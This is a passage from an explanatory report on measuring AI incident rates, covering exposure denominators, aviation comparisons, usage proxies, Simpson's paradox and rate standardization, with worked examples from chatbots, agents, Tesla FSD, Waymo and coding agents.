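A buyer, however, often wants to know the risk of getting a particular job done. Suppose the job takes one agent session, at a risk of 100 in a million. A chatbot session carries a risk of 20 in a million, so the agent is safer if the same job would take more than five chatbot sessions, or 25 messages. The table doesn't show how many sessions a job takes, so somebody would have to give a sample of jobs to both products and count them. The sample should include jobs that were attempted but not completed, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder and then gives up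 has still caused an incident.

The comparison of actions with messages is the weakest of the three because the units are different in kind. An agent's action may be harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, or it may send a payment that can't be reversed. A chatbot's message usually does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Companies may also log actions differently, so a command that runs a script with a hundred steps may count as one action at one company and a hundred at another. Similarly, if the 100 million chatbot messages include what users typed, only about half are replies that could contain an error, and the rate per reply is 8 per million.

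The agent's advantage in the last row depends on treating one action as equal to one message. If an analyst counted three actions as one message, the agent would have 6 incidents per million three-action units, which is worse than the chatbot's rate. The two rates are equal when two actions count as one message.

For these two products, comparing incidents per job in a sample of jobs is probably better than using any rate taken from the logs. Counting only the agent's actions that change something outside it, such as edits, purchases and sent emails, could make the units more alike. If 5 million of the 50 million actions did this and caused all the incidents, the agent's rate would be 20 per million. But the matching unit for the chatbot would be replies that somebody acted on, which its operator usually cannot count.

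### How aviation measures exposure

Aviation statisticians have had this problem for decades and publish several rates. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* gives airline accident rates per aircraft-mile, per departure and per flight hour, and its *Table 2-10* does the same for commuter airlines. In 2014, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, large American airlines had 0.159 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 0.311 per 100,000 departures and 0.0037 per million miles. These rates are based on the same accidents and imply an average flight of about two hours and 840 miles.

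The choice starts to matter when the flights differ in length. Darby (2012), in *Absolute Zero*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, compared large American airlines with commuter airlines in 2011:

| | Large airlines | Commuter airlines | Commuter rate relative to large airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.314 | 0.714 | 2.3 times |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 0.162 | 1.303 | 8 times |

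Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives the average flight length, which was just under two hours for the large airlines and about 33 minutes for the commuter airlines. A commuter airline therefore makes about 3.5 times as many take-offs and landings in an hour of flying. This is why the gap between the two groups is far larger by the hour than by departure, although their ranking is the same. No departure figures were available for air taxis, which fly on demand, so Darby could compare them only by the hour, the measure that makes short flights look worst.

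Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) measures exposure in departures because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, passenger miles or the number of aeroplanes in service. The breakdown by phase of flight supports this. Airlines based in North and Central America and the Caribbean had eight fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. Three happened on take-off, two on final approach and one on landing, phases that together take up about 5% of a 90-minute flight. None happened in the cruise, which takes up 57%. Eight accidents is a small sample, but an extra hour in the cruise evidently adds much less danger than an extra landing.

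A passenger-mile is one passenger carried for one mile. It is a suitable measure for a traveller choosing between a plane and a car for a trip of fixed distance. It is a poor measure of how safely an airline flies, because a full plane produces more passenger-miles than a half-empty one on the same route, with the same chance of a crash.

Analysts sometimes attribute a difference between two rates to the denominator when it comes from the numerator. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that fatal accidents had fallen from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures between 2024 and 2025, while deaths had risen from 65 to 78 per billion passengers. The trends differ because the first rate is based on accidents and the second on deaths, and a single crash killed 260 of the 387 people who died in 2025. Deaths per million departures also rose, from roughly 8 to 10.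 An analyst testing a new measure of exposure should keep the definition of an incident fixed until the test is finished.

### Use that does not carry a constant risk

Dividing incidents by exposure assumes that doubling the use doubles the incidents. When that is false, the rate depends on how the use was distributed as well as on the system.

Long tasks accumulate risk. If each action has the same independent chance p of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in a task of n actions is:

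**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about n × p when that product is small**

For the invented agent, p is 2 in a million, so a session of 50 actions has a risk of 100 in a million, as in the table. A session of 5,000 actions would have a risk of about 1%. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that agents can complete by themselves is doubling roughly every four months. If people assign longer tasks as soon as agents can handle them, incidents per task could rise steeply even if each action became somewhat safer.

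The chance of harm per action may also change within a task. Mengesha and colleagues note that chatbots differ in how much their responses degrade over long conversations, and that later models are much improved. Some of the suicides that led to lawsuits followed conversations of thousands of messages. For a model that degrades, 100 conversations of 10 messages are safer than one conversation of 1,000, but they count equally in a rate per message. By contrast, an agent that books travel may do nearly all its damage when it pays, in which case the length of the search beforehand hardly matters and bookings are the better unit.

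Analysts with access to the logs can check whether the session or the action is the better unit, much as Boeing did with departures, by grouping sessions by length and calculating the average number of incidents per session in each group. If long and short sessions have about the same average, the session is a good unit. If incidents rise in proportion to the number of actions, the action is better. If they rise faster than that, no single unit works, and analysts have to compare the systems separately for short and long sessions.

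Heavy users are often different from light ones. Suppose the invented agent's users divide like this:

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Sessions | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 50 | 300 |
| Incidents per million users | 4,000 | 667 |

The heavy users have learned what to check, so each of their sessions is one sixth as likely to lead to an incident. But they use the agent so much more that each of them is six times as likely to have an incident over the year. If the company then gains many new customers, its incident rate will rise per session and fall per user, even if the software doesn't change.

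Finally, one user may cause many incidents. If a single customer with a faulty set-up accounted for 60 of the agent's 100 incidents, and the other 40 each happened to a different person, there would still be 1,000 incidents per million users but only 410 affected users per million. The incident rate is the right one for estimating total harm, while the rate of affected users tells new customers how likely they are to be affected.

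The variation in monthly counts also shows clustering. If incidents happened independently and at a constant rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Abraham and colleagues found more variation than this among deepfake incidents, which they attribute to bursts of attention set off by famous cases, such as the Taylor Swift deepfake of January 2024. The size of the excess is unclear because one appendix gives a factor of 1.85 and another gives 12 to 14.

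### Missing denominators

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that no denominator is available in nearly every field except driving. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, and it is unclear whether the right unit would be files made, people who see them or situations in which they could do harm. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the relevant exposure is the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes, which employers do not have to disclose.

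Medicine has better records, and Santoro considers three possible units there. One is the inference, meaning every output of an AI system, whether or not a clinician sees it. Another is the AI-assisted decision, in which a clinician responds to a recommendation. The broadest is the patient encounter in which any AI system was active. For example, a hospital with 10 adverse events in 2,000 stays, each involving three AI-assisted decisions and 200 outputs, would have 5 adverse events per thousand stays, 1.7 per thousand decisions and 0.025 per thousand outputs. If the supplier's software refreshed its risk scores twice as often, the rate per output would halve even if no patients benefited.

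The decision looks like the best of the three measures, since that is when the AI can change the treatment. Santoro thinks hospitals could count such decisions if their record systems flagged them, which most do not. Even then, Santoro points out, the rate would not show that the AI had caused the harm, because some patients also do badly under care without AI.

Santoro overstates how much data is available on driving. The paper includes NHTSA's reporting rules among the sources that make both the numerator and the denominator of the rate observable, but those rules do not require mileage. It also fails to distinguish exposure that is unknown from exposure that is unpublished. Nobody knows how many deepfakes exist, but the makers of chatbots and agents know roughly how much people use their products, since many of them charge by usage. These usage figures are mostly unpublished, and a regulator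 could change that with a reporting rule.

Until then, outsiders have to use a *proxy*, a quantity they can observe in place of one they cannot. A proxy that is always the same fraction of the true exposure, even an unknown fraction, will give the right trend over time. To compare two systems, the fraction must also be the same for both, which is harder to ensure. In the invented example, each agent user accounts for 500 actions a year and each chatbot user for 100 messages, so using the number of users to compare the two systems would be misleading.

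For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site. A star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and discounted older stars with a half-life of 24 months, so a two-year-old star counts as half. The index tracks how available the tools are, as the researchers acknowledge, and not how much people use them. Someone who stars a tool may never run it, and someone who makes deepfakes on a commercial website adds no stars. The researchers also scaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so the highest month has exactly ten times the exposure of the lowest, regardless of how much the star count changed.

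The latest data show this effect. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period, yet the adjusted risk was back near its long-run average because the index had grown so much. The paper leaves open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or the index had just grown faster than the number of incidents, and this proxy can't be used to tell which. The broader finding, that risk moved to a higher level in March 2022, is more robust because it held with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, though every version relied on the same stars.

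Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurement, then combinations of proxies, then a range from experts. They give no rate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Exposure to deliberate attacks is especially difficult to measure, because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attempts go unreported. For fraud with cloned voices, the researchers could find only an exposure figure based on the general population, which they call a weak denominator. The number of people fraudsters targeted would be a better one.

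### Is use growing faster than harm?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the most ambitious use of proxies so far in trying to find an AI equivalent of deaths per vehicle-mile. It compares an index of incidents with an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The usage index averages five series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that models process, and business spending on access to models through programming interfaces. Business spending counts double to balance the consumer figures.

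By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. When the researchers left out any single series, this ratio still ended at 31% of its 2023 level or lower. It also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. In the exception, the incident index contained only the companies' own disclosures, which had hardly any data for 2023.

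The paper acknowledges the weaknesses of its measures. User numbers show how many people have adopted a product but not how much they do with it. Reasoning models, which can use vastly more text for a slightly better answer, inflate token counts, as does Google's practice of running AI on every search. Spending figures omit models that companies run themselves and don't account for falling prices. There are only three annual data points, and the incident index is weaker still because it counts lawsuits and blocked misuse along with actual harm. The researchers conclude that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents, but they do not claim to know the level of risk.

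That conclusion is reasonable for the indices, but it doesn't show that AI became 80% safer per use, because the incidents and the usage often come from different places. For example, the ratio of public incidents to business spending fell by 91%, but most of the incidents happened to consumers. Only one pairing in the paper takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about an eighth, while the ratio of the combined indices fell by an average of 56% a year. Moderation figures are also an imperfect measure of harm, because they rise when a company looks harder for violations, but this better-matched pair gives much less reason to think that each use has become safer.

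## Simpson's paradox in comparisons of incident rates

Even when the incidents and the exposure come from the same place, one system can have a lower incident rate than another overall but a higher rate in every stratum if their mixes of use differ. This is *Simpson's paradox*, named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects half a century earlier.

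In another invented example, a restricted assistant refuses most high-stakes tasks, while a general assistant accepts every task. Each performs a million tasks in a year.

| | Restricted assistant | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 950,000 | 400,000 |
| Incidents in routine tasks | 95 | 20 |
| Incidents per million routine tasks | 100 | 50 |
| High-stakes tasks | 50,000 | 600,000 |
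| Incidents in high-stakes tasks | 100 | 600 |
| Incidents per million high-stakes tasks | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **Incidents per million tasks overall** | **195** | **620** |

The general assistant has half the incident rate on both kinds of task, yet its overall rate is more than three times as high. The overall figure is the *crude rate*, which makes no adjustment for the mix of use. It is an average of the stratum rates, weighted by the share of exposure in each stratum:

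**crude rate = Σ w_s × h_s**

The overall incident rate is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 195 for the restricted assistant and 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 620 for the general assistant. A high-stakes task is 20 times as risky as a routine one for both products, but the share of tasks that are high-stakes is 12 times as large for the general assistant.

### When a reversal is possible

Subtracting one crude rate from the other and rearranging the terms separates the two causes of the gap. With G for the general assistant and R for the restricted one, and each sum running over the strata:

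**crude_G − crude_R = Σ w_R × (h_G − h_R) + Σ (w_G − w_R) × h_G**

The first sum is how much the rate would change if the general assistant took over the restricted assistant's tasks. It comes to 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −97.5. The second sum is the effect of the general assistant's different mix of tasks. It comes to (−0.55) × 50 + 0.55 × 1,000 = +522.5. The two sums add up to the gap of 425 per million.

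The ranking reverses only if the effect of the task mix is opposite to the effect of the stratum rates and larger. The mixes must therefore differ, because otherwise the second sum is zero. The ranges of the stratum rates must also overlap. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest stratum rates, so if the general assistant had caused fewer than 100 incidents per million even on high-stakes tasks, no mix could have given it a higher overall rate than the restricted one. With the rates in the table and the restricted assistant's mix unchanged, the ranking reverses once high-stakes tasks make up more than about 15% of the general assistant's work.

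Full reversals may be rare in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) cites simulations in which at most 3% of randomly generated tables had one. Reversals may be more common in comparisons of AI products, because operators often restrict a product to keep risky work away from it, and this is the pattern that produces them.

A smaller difference in the mix of cases, or an average over unlike cases, can still hide an effect. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested language models after training that targeted one kind of bias. On average, the other kinds of bias seemed unaffected. Separating ambiguous questions from clear ones showed that the models had become significantly worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, though the average hid the effect and did not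 fully reverse it.

### Which table to trust

Both the crude rates and the stratum rates in the invented example are correct, and no statistical test can show which to use. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, separates the reversal, which is ordinary arithmetic, from the paradox, which is the feeling that a reversal can't happen. People feel this because they read the rates as effects, and it seems impossible that switching to the general assistant could halve the risk of every task but triple the risk overall.

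Pearl proves that if an action makes an event more likely in every subgroup, it must also make the event more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Switching products therefore can't raise the incident rate for every type of task and lower the overall rate, unless the switch also changes the mix of tasks. The analyst has to ask whether the choice of product changes that mix.

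A firm should rely on the stratum rates if its choice of assistant doesn't change its mix of work. Suppose 95% of an accountancy firm's work is routine, whichever assistant it uses. The general assistant's incident rate there would be 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 97.5 per million, half the restricted assistant's 195.

Now suppose that the restriction is the safety measure being judged. Another firm's staff bring 400,000 routine and 600,000 high-stakes tasks a year to whichever assistant the firm installs. The general assistant accepts them all and causes 620 incidents. The restricted assistant accepts the routine tasks and about 21,000 of the high-stakes ones, so that high-stakes tasks again make up 5% of its work, and causes about 82 incidents. It has a higher incident rate on both kinds of task but causes far fewer incidents because it refuses most of the high-stakes ones. The crude rates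 correctly rank it as safer here, and an analyst who stratified by type of completed task would remove the effect that the firm wants to measure.

The other 579,000 tasks must be done another way or left undone. If people or other software do them, the restriction reduces total harm only if those replacements cause fewer than about 930 incidents per million tasks. The firm could also put the same restriction on the general assistant, an option that neither product's record covers. At the assistant's present rates, this would reduce its own incidents to about 41.

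Pearl's general rule, the *back-door criterion*, works on a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To estimate the effect of a product on incidents, an analyst should stratify by a variable only if it meets two conditions:

- The product does not affect the variable.
- The variable blocks every back-door path, meaning every route from the product to the incidents that begins with an arrow pointing into the product. Such a route exists if, for example, the type of business influences both which assistant a firm buys and how risky its tasks are.

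With real products, both explanations are often true at once. Firms with routine work tend to buy the restricted assistant, which then refuses some of what their staff ask for. In that case, neither the crude rates nor the rates per completed task measure the effect of the restriction. It is better to stratify by what users requested, whether or not the product refused it, and to count the incidents that followed from all requests of each kind. This requires a log of refusals, and it becomes less reliable as users stop asking for things they expect the product to refuse.

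Stratifying by a variable can bias the comparison even if the variable was fixed before the firm bought its assistant. Suppose that, before firms choose an assistant, an insurer audits those that ask for an audit and those with complicated businesses, which tend to have more incidents. Cautious firms ask for audits and also tend to buy the restricted assistant. The incautious firms in the audited group all have complicated businesses, so the general assistant will look worse in that group even if caution and complexity are unrelated in the population. Pearl's rule excludes the audit as a stratifying variable.

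Philosophers still argue about whether *confounding*, the distortion caused by an open back-door path, explains every case. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson’s Paradox Beyond Confounding*, contend that some reversals have nothing to do with it. That seems right, but it matters little to someone choosing a product, who needs to know what the choice would change. An insurer that only wants to know how many incidents per task it paid for last year can use the crude rate without a causal diagram.

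### Fatality rates in Italy and China

*Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares a Chinese study of 17 February 2020 with an Italian report of 9 March. The case fatality rate, which is the share of confirmed cases that end in death, was 4.4% in Italy (357 of 8,026) and 2.3% in China (1,023 of 44,672). Yet Italy had the lower rate in every age group in which anyone had died.

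| Age | Share of Italy's cases | Share of China's cases | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 22% | 46% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 50–59 | 18% | 22% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 60–69 | 18% | 19% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 22% | 9% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| 80 and over | 19% | 3% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| **All ages** | | | **4.4%** | **2.3%** |

About 41% of Italy's patients were 70 or older, compared with 12% of China's.

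The researchers treated age as something that the country affects, since a country's population, social habits and testing policy all influence how old its confirmed patients are. In their diagram, the country affects fatality both directly and through age, much as a restriction affects incidents through the mix of tasks. Switching both the age mix and the age-specific fatality rates from China's to Italy's raised the overall fatality rate by 2.2 percentage points. Switching only the age-specific rates lowered it by 0.8 points, and switching only the age mix raised it by 3.3. The last two figures don't add up to 2.2 because the 3.3 was calculated with China's age-specific rates. With Italy's rates, as in the formula above, the effect of the age mix is about 3.0.

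A stratified comparison can go out of date as quickly as a crude one. The early figures favoured Italy for a patient of a given age, but the direct effect changed sign around the middle of March, when observers described hospitals in northern Italy as close to collapse. From then on, Italy's age-specific rates, like its age mix, made its overall rate worse. The effect of the age mix stayed between 3 and 3.5 points.

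It also can't correct for differences in detection. The data cover only people who tested positive, and a country that tests mainly the very ill will have a high fatality rate at every age. On the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship where medical staff tested most of the people on board, more than half of the 619 detected cases had no symptoms, and the fatality rate was low.

Opposing effects were common even where the ranking didn't reverse. Von Kügelgen and colleagues made 132 comparisons among 11 countries and the ship. In 64 of them, the age mix and the age-specific rates pushed the overall figure in opposite directions.

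### Tesla's supervised driving, 2024 to 2025

The same effect may appear in Tesla's FSD, a deployed AI system, because the mix of roads it drives on changed quickly. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which supports the company's case for European approval, gives North American miles and collisions by type of road for January to October of both years. The motorway share of FSD's miles fell from 68.3% to 63.1%, and the share on more dangerous streets rose. That should raise the crude collision rate even if the software drives as well as before.

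The dashboard reports yearly changes for each type of road. Adding up its counts gives the change over all roads:

| Road | Share of miles, 2024 → 2025 | Major collisions per million miles, 2024 → 2025 | Change in major collision rate | Change in minor collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 68.3% → 63.1% | 0.101 → 0.118 | +17% | −6% |
| Arterial roads | 9.8% → 10.5% | 0.241 → 0.144 | −40% | −43% |
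| Busier town streets (urban collectors) | 18.7% → 22.1% | 0.672 → 0.383 | −43% | −40% |
| Local streets | 3.2% → 4.3% | 1.039 → 0.597 | −43% | −43% |
| **All roads** | | **0.251 → 0.200** | **−20%** | **−24%** |

The overall rate of major collisions, such as those in which an airbag deploys, fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025, from 106 in 422 million miles to 382 in 1,912 million, so there is no reversal. But the change in the mix of roads hid part of the improvement. If the mix had stayed as it was in 2024, the 2025 rates on each type of road would have produced a fall of 26% in major collisions and 28% in minor ones.

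Minor collisions became less frequent on all four types of road, but their crude rate could still have risen if the mix of roads had changed enough. The motorway share of miles would have had to fall to about 29%, with the other roads in their 2025 proportions to one another. The actual change was far too small for that.

The crude figure also hides an increase in the rate of major collisions on motorways. This increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44), since there were only 29 such collisions in 2024. Tesla adds that motorway rates also rose for manually driven Teslas, which would suggest a common cause. However, for its cars with active safety features, the evidence is a regression estimate of a 4.6% increase, while dividing the collisions by the miles in the same table gives a 0.8% decrease.

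Here too, whether to stratify depends on the question. Tesla attributes the move away from motorways to version 13 of the software, released at the end of 2024. If that is right, the system influenced its own mix of road types. To judge whether FSD drives better on a given kind of road, an analyst would still use the rates by road type. To estimate the release's total effect on collisions, the analyst would have to include the extra town driving and consider how the same trips would have gone under manual control. FSD's crude rate doesn't measure this effect, because a mile that moves from manual driving to FSD changes the totals for both.

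Road type is also a coarse stratum. Tesla says it can't separate the fleet's miles by traffic, weather or time of day. The improvement on each type of road would be larger than the table suggests if drivers who trusted the new version left it on in heavier traffic, and smaller if they used it on quieter streets.

The mix of roads has apparently kept changing. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, notes that roads other than motorways rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 rates in the dashboard, that change alone would raise the crude rate of major collisions by about 7%. The post also says that airbag crashes in January to September rose from a year earlier by 160% on motorways and 186% on other roads. These are totals for Tesla's driver-assistance systems, so showing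 that FSD had become less safe would require FSD's own crashes and miles for each type of road.

### Choosing the strata

A full reversal appears in records of AI coding agents, though the outcome measured is acceptance of their work, not harm. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from five agents. Overall, projects accepted 53.8% of requests with a human co-author and 79.8% of those by an agent alone. Among requests from one agent, Devin, the acceptance rate was 33.5 percentage points higher for those with a human co-author. Another agent, Codex, submitted 64.9% of all requests, had a high acceptance rate and rarely had a co-author, which raised the overall rate for agents working alone.

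That gap shrank to 1.6 points when the researchers compared requests within the same project, and chance could explain what remained. For a third agent, Copilot, the gap within projects was 36.2 points. It fell to 24.4 when the researchers adjusted for the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in each request, and to a statistically insignificant 4.8 among requests with more than one commit. Yu and colleagues conclude that no clear effect of co-authorship remains for any agent.

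The adjustments for agent and project are easy to defend, because both usually precede the decision to involve a person. Adjusting for the number of commits is more doubtful. If a human co-author adds a commit to fix the agent's mistake, the adjustment removes some of the benefit of having a co-author. The data may still support the researchers' conclusion, but the last step removes a bias only if Pearl's first condition holds.

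The same mistake could make a safer car look more dangerous. Suppose one driving system gets into 100 emergencies per million miles and crashes in 10% of them, while another sees trouble earlier, so it gets into only 20 but crashes in 20% of them. If all crashes begin as emergencies, the first system crashes 10 times per million miles and the second 4 times. An analyst who compared only crashes per emergency would rate the second system as twice as bad, because the emergencies it still gets into are the harder ones. Road type, weather at the start of a trip and the user's original request are usually safer variables to group by than anything that happens after the system starts work.

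Dividing data into finer groups doesn't necessarily make a comparison more accurate. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) uses plane geometry to construct such sequences of reversals. Someone who keeps dividing the data can therefore stop at whichever result suits them. Even if only 3% of splits produced a reversal, a vendor who tried 30 could expect to find about one.

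Dividing the data into small strata produces more results that are due to chance. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares five agents within nine types of task and leaves out any pairing in which one agent has fewer than 10 pull requests, which still leaves 64 tests. Without a correction for the number of tests, about three would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if the agents were equally good.

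The best protection is to choose the strata and write down the causal reason for each before looking at the incidents. Anyone who proposes another split afterwards should explain how the splitting variable influences both the choice of system and the risk, and report the other splits they tried.

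## Adjusting rates for different mixes of tasks and environments

Once the strata are fixed, the analyst has to combine several pairs of stratum rates into one comparison. There are two standard ways of doing this. In *direct standardization*, the analyst applies each system's stratum rates to one common mix of use:

**standardized rate = Σ W_s × h_s**

W_s is the share of stratum s in the common mix, and h_s is the system's own incident rate in that stratum. This is the crude rate formula with the common mix in place of the system's own mix.

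In *indirect standardization*, the analyst keeps the system's own mix and works out how many incidents a reference system would have had in the same use:

**standardized incident ratio = observed incidents / Σ (E_s × H_s)**

E_s is the system's exposure in stratum s, and H_s is the reference's incident rate there. A ratio of 0.5 means the system had half as many incidents as the reference would have had.

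Direct standardization is better for comparing several systems, because it applies the same mix to all of them, and for a buyer who knows what work the system will do and can use that as the common mix. But it requires a usable rate for every system in every stratum. Indirect standardization requires only the system's total incidents, its exposure by stratum and a reference with reliable rates. It therefore suits a new or small system with few incidents, compared with a large reference such as all human drivers.

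The choice of common mix affects the comparison only if one system's advantage varies between strata. The general assistant in the last example had half the restricted assistant's incident rate on both routine and high-stakes tasks, so its standardized rate is half the restricted assistant's on any mix.

### Tesla's collisions in 2025

Tesla's European approval dashboard contains enough data to do both calculations. It gives major collisions and miles in North America from January to October 2025 for FSD and for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking:

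| Road | FSD collisions | FSD miles (millions) | Manual collisions | Manual miles (millions) | FSD rate / manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 142 | 1,205.98 | 2,430 | 11,409.10 | 0.55 |
| Arterial roads | 29 | 201.38 | 1,153 | 2,510.83 | 0.31 |
| Urban collectors | 162 | 422.59 | 6,275 | 8,258.19 | 0.50 |
| Local streets | 49 | 82.11 | 2,810 | 2,811.67 | 0.60 |
| **All roads** | **382** | **1,912.06** | **12,668** | **24,989.79** | **0.39** |

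The crude ratio of 0.39 means 61% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD. However, 63% of FSD's miles were on motorways, compared with 46% of the manual miles, and motorways have the lowest collision rate for both FSD and manual driving. The crude ratio is lower than the ratio on three of the four types of road.

For direct standardization to the manual mix, multiply FSD's rate on each type of road by the manual miles there. For indirect standardization, multiply the manual rates by FSD's miles:

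| Road | Collisions over the manual miles at FSD's rates | Collisions over FSD's miles at manual rates |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 1,343 | 257 |
| Arterial roads | 362 | 92 |
| Urban collectors | 3,166 | 321 |
| Local streets | 1,678 | 82 |
| **Total** | **6,549** | **752** |

The direct ratio is 6,549 / 12,668 = 0.52, and the indirect ratio is 382 / 752 = 0.51. With the same mix of roads, FSD had about half as many major collisions per mile as manual driving. The difference in road mix accounted for a little over a third of the gap between the crude rates. FSD's rate is lower on each of the four road types, so no mix of them could reverse the ranking, and the ratio would always fall between 0.31 and 0.60.

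The two methods give results that agree here, but the direct figure depends more on strata with little data. The indirect ratio counts every observed collision once, whereas the direct total weights collisions by how many more miles the manual fleet drove on that type of road. FSD drove only 82 million miles on local streets and the manual fleet drove 34 times as many, so each of FSD's 49 local collisions counts as 34 in the direct total. Each of its motorway collisions counts as about nine.

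Neither calculation removes differences within a type of road. Tesla lists four factors that it cannot control for across its fleet:

- traffic density and congestion
- weather and the condition of the road surface
- time of day and lighting
- the complexity of the situation, such as unprotected turns, merging in heavy traffic and construction zones

Tesla acknowledges that these factors may affect when drivers switch FSD on, and describes its results as observational associations. The cars may also differ, because the FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, one generation of Tesla's onboard computer, and Tesla mentions no such limit for the manual figures.

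Driving conditions could explain the whole difference if they were uneven enough. Suppose that difficult conditions triple the collision rate on every type of road. FSD would show a ratio of 0.51 with no real advantage if 48% of manual miles, but none of FSD's, were driven in those conditions. If 10% of FSD's miles were also driven in them, the manual share would have to be about 68% to produce the same ratio.

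Late-night driving alone cannot produce a difference that large. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), midnight to 4 am accounts for 1.5% of human mileage, with crash rates up to six times the average. Those hours would then contain at most 9% of crashes, so a system never used during them would have a crash rate only about 8% lower. But several such factors together could account for a good part of FSD's apparent advantage.

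### Ratios that cannot be ranked

The system with the lowest indirectly standardized ratio may not be the safest, because each ratio uses a different mix of tasks and environments.

Two hypothetical fleets both have FSD's 2025 collision rate on each type of road. Fleet A drives 90% of its miles on arterial roads and 10% on local streets, and Fleet B does the reverse. A has 0.189 collisions per million miles, and manual Teslas driving the same mix of roads would have 0.513, a ratio of 0.37. B has 0.551, and manual Teslas driving its mix would have 0.945, a ratio of 0.58. A therefore seems much safer than B, although only their mix of roads differs.

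Suppose that B improves to 20% fewer collisions per mile than A on both types of road. Its ratio falls to 0.47, which is still worse than A's. Direct standardization to an even split between the two road types correctly ranks B as safer, with 0.30 collisions per million miles compared with 0.37 for A.

The indirect ratio is an average of the rate ratios in each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of the expected incidents. Most of the weight in Fleet A's ratio comes from arterial roads, where FSD's advantage over manual driving is largest. Analysts can safely rank two indirect ratios if the ratios use the same reference and the systems have the same mix, or if each system's advantage over the reference is the same in every stratum. They can seldom confirm the second condition when they have only a total count of incidents, and having only a total is often why they chose the indirect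 method.

### Waymo's location-adjusted benchmark

Waymo uses the indirect method to compare its cars with human drivers, with small areas of each city as strata. Waymo reports that drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets (all roads except motorways) at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Rates also vary within a city, and a taxi service's passengers determine where it drives.

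Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, set out the method. All of them worked at Waymo. They took police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in 2022 and combined them with federal estimates of traffic on each road. They then divided the counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each cell. The benchmark weights these rates by where Waymo drives:

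**adjusted benchmark = Σ w_s × H_s**

Here w_s is the share of Waymo's miles in cell s and H_s is the human crash rate there. The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their miles over the county as Waymo does. Multiplying it by Waymo's mileage gives the expected number of crashes used in the indirect method.

In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, it raised the rate by 14%, from 4.31 to 4.91. It raised the rate of injury crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 19% in Phoenix and 34% in Los Angeles. The rate for serious injuries in Los Angeles hardly changed.

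Chen and colleagues call the benchmark dynamic because it changes as the service grows. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a district with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, so the adjustment at first lowered the benchmark crash rate for human drivers. It began to raise that rate once the cars moved into the busier northeast. A fixed citywide benchmark would therefore have made Waymo look safer relative to human drivers than it was early on, and less safe than it was later.

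Time of day can be a stratum too. Chen and colleagues had the necessary traffic data only for San Francisco, from 2016:

| Time | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Human rate of police-reported crashes (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am–6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am–9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am–3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm–6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
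| 6:30 pm–3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

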